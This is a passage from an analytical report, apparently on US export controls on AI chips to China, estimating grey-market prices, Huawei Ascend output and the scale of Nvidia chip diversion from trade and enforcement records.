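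On the grey market, where middlemen resell chips outside Nvidia's authorised channels, the B300 itself sells at a higher price. In October, *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), put the American factory price of a B300 server at about $550,000 and the April price in Shenzhen at 5.5 to 7 million yuan, or roughly $0.8 million to $1 million. The black-market price was $2.8 million by 9 November, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and reached as much as $3.4 million later that month, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

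Renting is the remaining option. A B300 rented for $4.55 an hour in late 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to an index from the New York startup Liquid Compute cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

| Supply | Cost of the run | Cost multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B300, bought at US prices | $0.4 billion | 1 |
| H200, bought under licence | $0.8–1.3 billion | 2.0–3.1 |
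| H20, bought under licence | $1.5–4.1 billion | 3.7–9.9 |
| Huawei 910C | $0.7–2.0 billion | 1.8–4.8 |
| B300, grey market, April 2026 | $0.6–0.7 billion | 1.4–1.6 |
| B300, grey market, November 2026 | $1.6–1.9 billion | 3.9–4.7 |
| B300, rented abroad before the November rule | $0.7–1.2 billion | 1.7–2.9 |

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the chips alone, without servers or networks. It finds that the B300 delivers 5.16 times as much performance per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. Both figures fall within the ranges in the table. The US government takes 25 per cent of H200 sales, and if buyers bore all of that fee, the B300's advantage over the H200 could reach about 3.8 times.

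Most of the multiple in the rental row comes from renting rather than from the controls, since an American company that rents also pays far more per hour than one that owns its chips. A Chinese developer renting in Malaysia at the going rate paid about the same as an American renter. Such rentals were a large gap in the controls until the November rule on remote access.

The prices in the Huawei row were available only to buyers who could get the chips, and Huawei could not make enough of them. At list price, 910Cs were a cheaper way to train a large model than H20s, and by November they probably cost no more than smuggled B300s.

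### The forecast of a tenfold penalty

CNAS's forecast of a tenfold cost penalty by 2027 comes from Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*. He assumed that the controls would work perfectly and that Chinese developers would get no chip better than Nvidia's A100 of 2020. Everyone else's chips, meanwhile, would double in performance per dollar every 2.1 years. The penalty then depends only on the date:

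*penalty = 2^(years since 2020 ÷ 2.1)*

The projection is 3.7 for 2024, 5.2 for 2025, 7.2 for 2026 and 10.1 for 2027. Scharre called it an upper bound on cost, though he also thought it understated the engineering difficulty of using so many older chips.

Scharre seems to have been about right on the hardware but wrong on the policy. His first assumption had already failed when he published, because Nvidia sold large numbers of H800s to China until October 2023. Developers who stocked up faced almost no cost penalty while those chips remained competitive. The forecast is much more accurate for a developer limited to H20s. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure of 5.16 is almost exactly what Scharre's formula gives for 2025, and the whole-cluster estimate in the table reaches 9.9. H200 licensing then cut the penalty to about 2.6 in 2026, when Scharre's forecast was above 7.

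He also expected a frontier run to cost an unrestricted developer about $1.5 billion in 2026. Poleg's figure of hundreds of millions is well below that, although companies now disclose so little that larger runs may have gone unrecorded. The cheaper a run is, the more easily a restricted developer can afford any given multiple of its cost.

### What grey-market prices and rents show

Chinese buyers would not pay five or six times the American price for B300s if they could get them at that price, so the premium is good evidence that the controls restrict supply. Its growth during 2026 suggests that the restriction tightened, but the size of the premium is much less reliable than its existence.

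One reason is that few of the quoted sales may take place, perhaps because middlemen offer more servers than are available. One broker whom Caijing followed spent two months in Shenzhen without completing a deal. At a hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying, he found 40 or 50 people waiting, and everyone he asked was another middleman. Ferreira reported that people can find restricted chips in Shenzhen just by asking the right person. But resellers there said B300s had run out, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese report that draws on the South China Morning Post.

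Prices also depend heavily on delivery. In September a server available immediately in Shenzhen cost more than 15 million yuan, while a contract for delivery in four to eight weeks cost 10.3 million. The discount partly reflects the risk that the seller won't deliver. If a seller agreed to 7 million yuan and the market price had risen to 13 million by the time the server arrived, the seller could pay a 30 per cent penalty, resell the server, and still make almost 4 million more than by honouring the contract.

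No one can equip a frontier laboratory at these prices either. The run described above would need 12,500 servers to finish in 64 days, and most of Caijing's brokers were trying to sell one or a few at a time. An order for thousands would raise the price or go unfilled. The quoted price is what one more server costs, and a developer's average cost can be much lower. If a developer gets nine-tenths of its compute at a multiple of 1.5 and the rest at 4.5, its average multiple is 1.8.

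Chips are scarce outside China too. In November, the delivery time for new B300 orders was 26 to 40 weeks, so part of the Chinese premium is for immediate delivery, which an American buyer would also pay extra for. B300 rents rose 58 per cent in the year to late November, even after a recent fall. If the US price of a server available immediately had risen by the same proportion, it would be about $870,000, and a $3.4 million server in Shenzhen would cost about four times the US price rather than six.

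State subsidies distort the evidence in the other direction. If a local government pays part of a developer's bill, or Huawei sells chips below cost with state support, the developer's accounts understate what the controls cost China. The cost multiple should include the subsidy, because someone in China still pays it.

Changes in rents after the November rule may be the best price evidence available. B300 rents inside China rose by almost 10 per cent from mid-November, according to 方's report, while the American rent fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. Chinese rents therefore rose by about 18 per cent relative to American ones. A rule that cut Chinese developers off from foreign data centres would have this effect, whereas worldwide shortages should move Chinese and American rents in the same direction. However, the periods don't match exactly and cover only a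 few weeks.

The controls probably also caused part of the fall in American prices. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that Asian data centres that had lost their Chinese customers began offering the capacity to Americans, and that sellers put thousands of B300s up for resale. The cost multiple can therefore rise partly because chips become cheaper for non-Chinese buyers.

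### When a cost becomes a delay

A developer with a fixed budget can wait until better methods make the model affordable. Scharre estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months through better algorithms alone, and RAND gives a similar eight months. The wait is then

*wait in months = 8.4 × log₂(cost multiple)*

A cost multiple of 2 means a wait of about 8 months, a multiple of 4 about 17, and a multiple of 10 about 28. The 28-month wait is longer than the 20 months implied by CNAS's overall trend, which also included improvements in chips, but it agrees with Scharre's prediction that developers under the controls would trail by two to three years. These developers have trailed by no more than about a year, which suggests that they faced lower multiples, spent more money, or learned from American models. The wait would grow if leading laboratories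 kept their methods secret.

Large companies can often pay more instead of waiting. A fourfold cost multiple adds about $1.2 billion to the $410 million run. That is about 2% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a company of that size could easily afford it. IFP thought that state subsidies could easily cover the extra cost of B30As. But if the multiple also applies to experiments, a $4 billion research programme would cost $16 billion, and many companies would have to run fewer experiments. This would delay their later models, even if they could still afford each final run.

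Money helps less when there aren't enough chips to buy. Weaker chips can be run for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. By then, better chips and methods have usually appeared, so starting later would have been quicker. Finishing the example run in nine months would take about 360,000 H20s.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 is the xAI site with about 555,000 Blackwell chips, and each chip is about as fast as a B300, it could complete the example run in about 12 days. Horinger, running nothing else, would need five to nine months, depending on how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. A Chinese developer with the whole site could train a model of Grok 4's size but would have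 little chance to repeat a failed run.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to Reuters reporting that 方 cites. The number of chips Chinese factories can make will determine whether that spending buys the companies more compute or only raises the price of the same chips.

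## Production inventories as evidence of China's domestic output

No Chinese company publishes the number of AI chips it makes. Outside estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 to about 800,000, and those for 2026 from about 250,000 to 2 million. Analysts made most of these estimates by counting parts, and they disagree mainly about which parts to count and where those parts came from.

### From wafers to finished chips

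An AI chip contains one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and usually several stacks of HBM. A chipmaker cuts the dies from round wafers, and a packaging factory joins them to the memory. Some dies and some packages fail, and the share that works is the yield. The estimate follows the same steps:

*logic output = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip*

*memory output = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip*

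*finished chips = the smaller of the two × packaging yield*

Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In his forecast of how much AI compute China would acquire in 2026, Erich Grunewald estimated that about 7 million HBM3 stacks would yield about 590,000 910Cs, assuming a packaging yield of 70 per cent. Seven million stacks are enough for 875,000 chips, and a 70 per cent yield reduces that to 612,500, about 4 per cent above Grunewald's estimate. The difference could be rounding, since 6.74 million stacks would give 590,000.

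The result moves in proportion to each input:

| Change to the inputs | Finished chips |
| --- | --- |
| None | 612,500 |
| Packaging yield of 50 per cent | 437,500 |
| Packaging yield of 90 per cent | 787,500 |
| 5 million stacks | 437,500 |
| 2 million stacks | 175,000 |
| Four stacks per chip | 1,225,000 |

Memory supply is the least certain of these inputs. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce two million stacks in 2026. They thought this would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which leaves no room for packaging losses. The last row is included because Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT uses four stacks, so the same number can supply twice as many (weaker) chips.

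Grunewald's forecast assumes that dies are plentiful, and they probably are. Patel and colleagues thought 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC would be ample for Ascend production, and they estimated SMIC's total capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A 910C die is about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer. Even if only 18 per cent of them worked, 20,000 wafers a month would supply enough dies for 1.7 million two-die 910Cs a year, about twice as many as 7 million memory stacks allow.

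The 18 per cent follows from an illustration by Epoch AI. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

*yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)*

If 70 per cent of small phone dies work, then at the same defect density 18 per cent of 910C dies and 35 per cent of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would work. About 143 Ascend 950 dies fit on a wafer. One wafer would therefore yield enough working dies for 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs, and the 950s would together provide more than twice as much compute. Real yields are probably higher, because chipmakers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. Even so, the extra compute per wafer is likely why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has less silicon than its predecessor.

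Timing assumptions can affect an output estimate as much as yield assumptions. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to put 30,000 wafers a month into HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches that rate only in December 2026 and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip output using Chinese HBM by three quarters.

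### Rival counts for 2025 and 2026

Chip counts are hard to compare without adjusting for performance. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, and its totals imply a ratio of about 0.79 for the older 910C. The last column below applies those two ratios to each forecast.

| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | 2026 output in H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
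| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis (Chinese memory only in 2026) | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 0.20–0.24 million |
| Grunewald | – | 590,000 | 0.47 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 0.65 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 0.88 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 1.3 million |

The Commerce Department's figure, from June 2025, covers AI chips made in China, while most other figures cover Huawei alone. Epoch puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI compute at about 80 per cent, so a national total would be roughly a quarter higher than the Huawei figures. Huawei's public roadmap lists the speed, memory and launch date of each chip but no quantities. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches Epoch's median.

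The Council on Foreign Relations figures come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argued in December 2025 against selling H200s to China. McGuire calls 800,000 chips in 2025 double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published 805,000 three months earlier. McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but the September report gives a figure of about that size as its forecast for 2026. The argument still holds despite these errors, because its high case uses 800,000 chips and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia.

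SemiAnalysis's and Epoch's estimates for 2025 agree closely, but they are not independent, because Epoch takes its forecast of CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis and uses the same count of stockpiled memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* provides a more independent check on China's total compute. It compares an estimate based on chip supply with one based on the needs of Chinese models, and both came to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. That total includes imported chips, and the researchers were confident of it only to within an order of magnitude, so it can't show whether Huawei made 400,000 or 800,000 chips in a year.

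Epoch estimates that the number of chips Huawei produces will nearly double from 2025 to 2026. Their total compute rises by only about half, from roughly 580,000 H100 equivalents to 880,000, because most of the 2026 chips are 950s, which provide less compute than the average 2025 chip. (The 2025 figure uses SemiAnalysis's chip mix and counts a 910B, which has one die, as half a 910C.) Unit counts are more misleading in comparisons with Nvidia. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are about a quarter of the number Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2026, but they provide less than 4 per cent as much compute.

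H100 equivalents are also flawed, because they are based on a chip's specified speed rather than its measured performance. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, below the 79 per cent its specifications suggest. The unit also leaves out memory performance. The 950PR, the version of the 950 that Huawei makes most, moves data at half the speed of the 910C, so it is poorly suited to some work however fast its arithmetic is.

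### Dies and memory from abroad

Much of what Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 used dies made by TSMC, so it does not count as Chinese output here. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that TSMC made for Huawei in violation of the controls. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. Even if packaging ruined a fifth of TSMC's dies, the rest would have been enough for every Ascend shipped in both years.

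SMIC did make Ascend dies in that period, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to last until about mid-2026. But the shipment totals alone can't show that SMIC made any. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs, citing the 950's lower performance as a sign that Chinese factories struggle to make such chips. The die-size calculation suggests a milder explanation, that SMIC could make the larger dies but wasted too many of them.

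The memory was also foreign. China obtained about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took effect, and Samsung shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, in the few weeks between the rule's announcement and enforcement. Epoch estimates what was left for 2026 by assuming that 80 per cent of the stacks went to Huawei and subtracting the memory used in 910,000 earlier chips, allowing for a packaging yield of 80 per cent. The remainder is enough for 280,000 910Cs.

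The result of this subtraction is sensitive to the assumptions behind it, because the remainder is small compared with the numbers that go into it. About 150,000 chips' worth would be left if Huawei received 70 per cent of the stacks, and about 410,000 if it received 90 per cent. Lowering the assumed packaging yield to 70 per cent also cuts the estimate to 150,000. Epoch then adds 150,000 chips' worth of memory that it thinks smugglers supplied, a figure it calls highly speculative.

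The full estimate for 2026 separates into four groups:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.38 million |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.34 million |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.12 million |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.04 million |

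Chips with Chinese memory make up about 0.5 million of the 0.88 million H100 equivalents, up from almost none in 2025. Output of all Ascend chips grows by about half in 2026. Counting only the chips with Chinese memory gives a better guide to what China can sustain, because the stockpile is running out.

The 950PR is also the main reason output in 2026 exceeds what SemiAnalysis expected. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascends without more foreign HBM. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, which is meant for the part of language-model work that needs the least memory speed.

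### The latest figures on SMIC, CXMT and Huawei

The most specific figures for SMIC's capacity are still SemiAnalysis's forecasts from September 2025, which rise from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. SMIC's financial results are consistent with rapid growth. The newsletter China AI Dispatch reports that SMIC forecast a 14 to 16 per cent rise in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and that its co-chief executive spoke of an "AI siphon effect" drawing work into Chinese factories. But revenue covers phone chips and everything else SMIC makes, so it is weak evidence about Ascend production.

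SMIC's technology is improving much more slowly. The process used to make the 950's dies fits about 113 million transistors in a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only 20 per cent. Huawei still plans to quadruple performance per chip by 2028, so it will have to put much more silicon into each package, which will reduce yield somewhat.

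CXMT has expanded very quickly in ordinary memory. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a less established source than the others, puts the company's capacity at about 290,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 100,000 two years earlier. It also reports that CXMT is moving about 60,000 of those wafers to HBM3, twice the SemiAnalysis figure, with mass production due only at the end of 2026. Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that in September CXMT announced new chips of the slower type that the 950PR probably uses.

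It is still unclear whether CXMT makes HBM in quantity. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet doing so, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the maker. If that is right, Epoch's figure of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory is too high, and the stricter count of domestic output falls from 0.5 million H100 equivalents towards 0.38 million. CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly. Ordinary memory was so expensive in early 2026 that the company earned about $3.4 billion in one quarter, and it can't use the wafers it moves to HBM to make more ordinary memory.

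Price rises suggest that the shortage worsened over the summer. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that Huawei raised its quoted price for a 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Epoch had assumed a price of about $20,000. Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese rival, raised its prices by 20 to 30 per cent.

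Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. But according to a report by The Information, summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has told some customers that the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If so, an earlier launch would add to Huawei's shipments without adding much to domestic output in the strict sense.

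Estimates for later years depend almost entirely on CXMT's HBM production, which SemiAnalysis expects to reach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. On that assumption, Epoch estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, roughly eight times as many as in 2026.

### Training models and running them

Chinese chips now run some leading Chinese models for large numbers of users, but they have done much less of the training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* uses data on 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024. Developers trained more than 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek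 also used Western chips to generate most of its answers to users.

Training a model is harder than running one because thousands of chips have to work together and constantly exchange results, so a fault or a slow link delays all of them. A trained model can run on far fewer chips, and a failure there affects only some users. Running a model can also be split into two stages. Processing the user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating the answer piece by piece depends more on memory speed. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and the 950DT for the second.

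The clearest evidence of large-scale use came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 hardware was already handling substantial production traffic. Over a two-hour period, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Half of users waited no more than 277 milliseconds for the first token, and answers arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

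Those speeds are good for the user, but they don't measure how much work each chip does. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that each 950DT card at full load read about 930,000 tokens of input a second, but the system had already processed 97.2 per cent of them and stored the results in a cache. The card processed new text at about 26,000 tokens a second. DeepSeek calculated that a card brings in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a card costing 250,000 yuan and running around the clock would earn back its price in about three months, before electricity and other costs, which helps explain why buyers accept the higher prices.

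DeepSeek did not disclose how many Ascends it uses or what share of its traffic they carry, and the announcement concerned running models, not training them. But using Ascends to run models can free Nvidia chips for training. A large supply of chips suitable only for running models could therefore shorten the delay in training new models.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its software tools. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. They call Huawei's software mature, while Epoch considers it years behind Nvidia's and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can. Shan and Patel tested the 950PR themselves, which supports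 their view, but a leading model trained entirely on Ascends would be much stronger evidence.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Controls on finished chips may increase China's domestic output, because Huawei gains customers when the US keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China. Controls on tools and memory may reduce output, because they make it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. Much of the debate over whether "the controls" have backfired fails to separate these two effects.

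Reasonable evidence supports the first effect. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but by 2024 it was spending $7.3 billion a year and was the world's fourth-largest buyer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) likewise expected the two companies to dominate chip sales for AI servers. Developers who can't buy Nvidia chips also find faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them, as DeepSeek has done. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China's Good Enough AI Stack* concludes that the controls delay a Chinese alternative but also make one inevitable.

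However, China was pursuing self-sufficiency well before October 2022. Beijing published its Made in China 2025 plan, which covered semiconductors, in 2015. CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018. Patel and colleagues argue that Beijing would never have accepted lasting dependence on foreign hardware, and compare its chip policy with its exclusion of Google in the 2010s. Beijing has also limited imports of the H200, which adds to the protection from foreign competition that US controls give Chinese chipmakers.

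The growth of CXMT's ordinary memory business is a reason to be cautious about attributing all of Huawei's growth to the American chip controls. The controls do not stop foreign companies from selling standard memory in China, yet CXMT nearly tripled its capacity in two years. State support and high prices were apparently enough to drive that expansion. The comparison is imperfect, because CXMT may have expanded partly because it expected Huawei to need its HBM.

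SemiAnalysis estimated that with enough memory Huawei could have made 1.2 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million in 2026 instead of 300,000. The 2026 gap is smaller, but still large, if Huawei makes 1.5 million, as Epoch expects. The estimate also assumes that customers would buy 5 million Ascends, when many would probably have bought Nvidia's chips if those were freely available. It therefore applies to lifting the memory controls while keeping the chip controls, not to lifting both.

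Supply currently seems to limit Huawei's output more than demand does. Prices rose by a fifth or more in two months over the summer, and by November Huawei was asking some customers to find their own memory. Under these conditions, extra demand mostly raises the price of the chips Huawei can already make. Revenue from a protected market could still increase output by funding new factories and better software, but this would take several years.

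Several kinds of evidence could separate the two effects:

- Orders and prices after each change in the rules. If protection drives Huawei's growth, its orders and investment should weaken when Nvidia's chips become available, as the H20 did again in 2025 and the H200 in 2026. The test works only if Beijing lets buyers import them.
- Stocks of unsold chips. If Ascends pile up in warehouses, demand is the limit, and the chip controls help Huawei by removing a competitor. If finished dies pile up for want of memory, supply is the limit.
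- Investment plans from before October 2022. Spending that companies or local governments had already approved can't be a response to the later rules.
- Progress on controlled and uncontrolled steps. If tool controls are the main limit, Chinese companies should advance faster where they can still buy foreign equipment.

The export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond one die on top of another. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Huawei has built its long-term plans around stacking, while SMIC's transistor density remains about half of TSMC's. This pattern is what one would expect if the tool controls were working, but it could also reflect Chinese companies' decades of experience packaging chips for foreign customers.

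HBM is the hardest case to interpret because the ban on foreign memory both holds back Huawei and protects CXMT from foreign competition. If CXMT reaches 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028, the ban may have helped create a domestic supplier that makes the ban less effective. Judging that would require CXMT's HBM production plans from before December 2024, when Huawei could still buy HBM from Samsung.

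## Trade and enforcement records as evidence of diversion

Analysts infer the number of chips smuggled into China from trade statistics, data centre inventories and court cases, because nobody counts the chips as they enter. Their central estimates run from about 100,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 alone to as many as 2 million for all years up to December 2026. Much of the uncertainty arises because no one has measured how much smuggling goes undetected.

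### Gaps in trade statistics

When servers go from Malaysia to China, both governments should record the shipment, and an analyst can subtract one record from the other:

*trade gap = imports from Malaysia that China records − exports to China that Malaysia records*

Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. A gap like this can reveal smuggling because the exporter has a reason to hide a sale that American law forbids, while the importer mostly doesn't, since selling the chips inside China is legal.

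Legal trade can produce the same gap. China records the country where a product was made, while exporting countries generally record where they send it. If a Malaysian factory ships a server to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a company in Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia makes a lot of servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled them in the state of Johor since 2023, and that the American company Super Micro can ship up to 5,000 racks a month from its new plant there. Some Malaysian servers are legal to sell in China, including ordinary ones without AI chips and, for most of 2024 and 2025, those with Nvidia's H20.

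The statistics are also rough. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $1.87 billion in March 2025, while TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion for the same month, though both cite the same Taiwanese agency. Either figure is far above the $3.4 million of March 2023, but Malaysia was also building data centres very quickly, so its imports alone are weak evidence of smuggling.

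The SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a much larger mismatch. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. The article attributes the gap to goods that pass through other countries, so the ratio shows that the trade is indirect but not that it is illegal.

Their better evidence is the price of the servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026, which averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, more than those Taiwan sent to the United States. Ordinary servers cost far less, so most of the value was probably in AI servers. This doesn't prove smuggling, because they could have been legal H200 servers. BIS has licensed H200 sales since January, and a server with eight H200s costs $400,000 to $500,000. However, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) reports that China had not received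 any H200s by April, so licensed sales can't explain the shipments early in the year.

Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If it was all eight-chip servers costing $400,000 each, $11 billion would amount to 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips.

### Chips shipped and chips found

Another approach is to compare the chips a company has imported with the chips that inspectors can find in its data centres. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts these to about 111,000 H100 equivalents, because most seem to be newer Blackwell chips.

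The missing chips could be in China, in a warehouse, on their way to a new site, or in a building that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI therefore allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none of them. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which makes diversion more plausible but does not show where any chip went.

Enforcement dates can be a poor guide to when diversion happened, because the government may delay acting. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it held back an Entity List designation for months. BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on 23 November 2026, after leaks had turned the case into a political scandal and at least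 a year after the suspected diversion.

SemiAnalysis applies the same subtraction to the whole world and finds many more GPUs leaving factories than it can locate in data centres outside China. This gap is harder to interpret than the one in the Megaspeed case, because chips in any data centre missing from the inventory look smuggled. Chips that have not yet been installed also add to the gap. Feith cites an estimate that American companies will produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026. If the average chip waits two months between the factory and its first use, about 1.1 million are in transit or storage at any moment, which is more than most estimates of all the chips ever smuggled to China.

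### Adding up cases

Epoch AI has compiled twelve diversion schemes described by prosecutors and journalists. Together they cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and Super Micro, make up almost nine-tenths of that computing power. In a March 2026 indictment, federal prosecutors accused people at Super Micro, including a co-founder, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI counts those servers as 141,000 H100 equivalents.

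The total therefore depends heavily on how an analyst treats two unproven allegations. The indictment explicitly says that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, though it also alleges that most of the rest went there. Counting only the $510 million and leaving out Megaspeed would cut the total from 282,000 to about 59,000.

Analysts also can't add these cases to the trade gap, because they may involve the same chips. The Super Micro scheme allegedly ran through Malaysia, and Megaspeed's data centres are there. At about $31,000 per chip, the price the indictment implies, Juniewicz's $3.2 billion gap would be roughly 100,000 chips, fewer than the 130,000 covered by the two cases combined.

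Seizures need different treatment because a seized chip never arrives, and Epoch AI rightly excludes attempts that are known to have failed. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, or about 30 servers at $400,000 each, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). A rise in Malaysian seizures would also be hard to interpret, because Malaysia only began to require permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025.

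Public records show very little of the trade in diverted chips. C4ADS searched Chinese procurement documents from July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. In Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the Malaysian trade gap. The 56 chips still matter for the goal of keeping American technology from the Chinese military, because most of the universities and institutes that bought them have ties to China's government and defence industry.

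### Scaling for what nobody has found

Known cases are a poor guide to the total unless we also know what share of smuggling they represent. The adjustment is

*diverted chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light*

A simplified version of Epoch's calculation shows which input matters most. Suppose that three-quarters of the Super Micro chips reached China, along with half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all those in the smaller cases. That makes 191,000 H100 equivalents. Taking off another fifth for inaccurate reporting, as Epoch does in its central case, leaves 153,000. The result then depends on the detection rate:

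| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Total diverted, in H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| 80 per cent | 190,000 |
| 25 per cent | 610,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |

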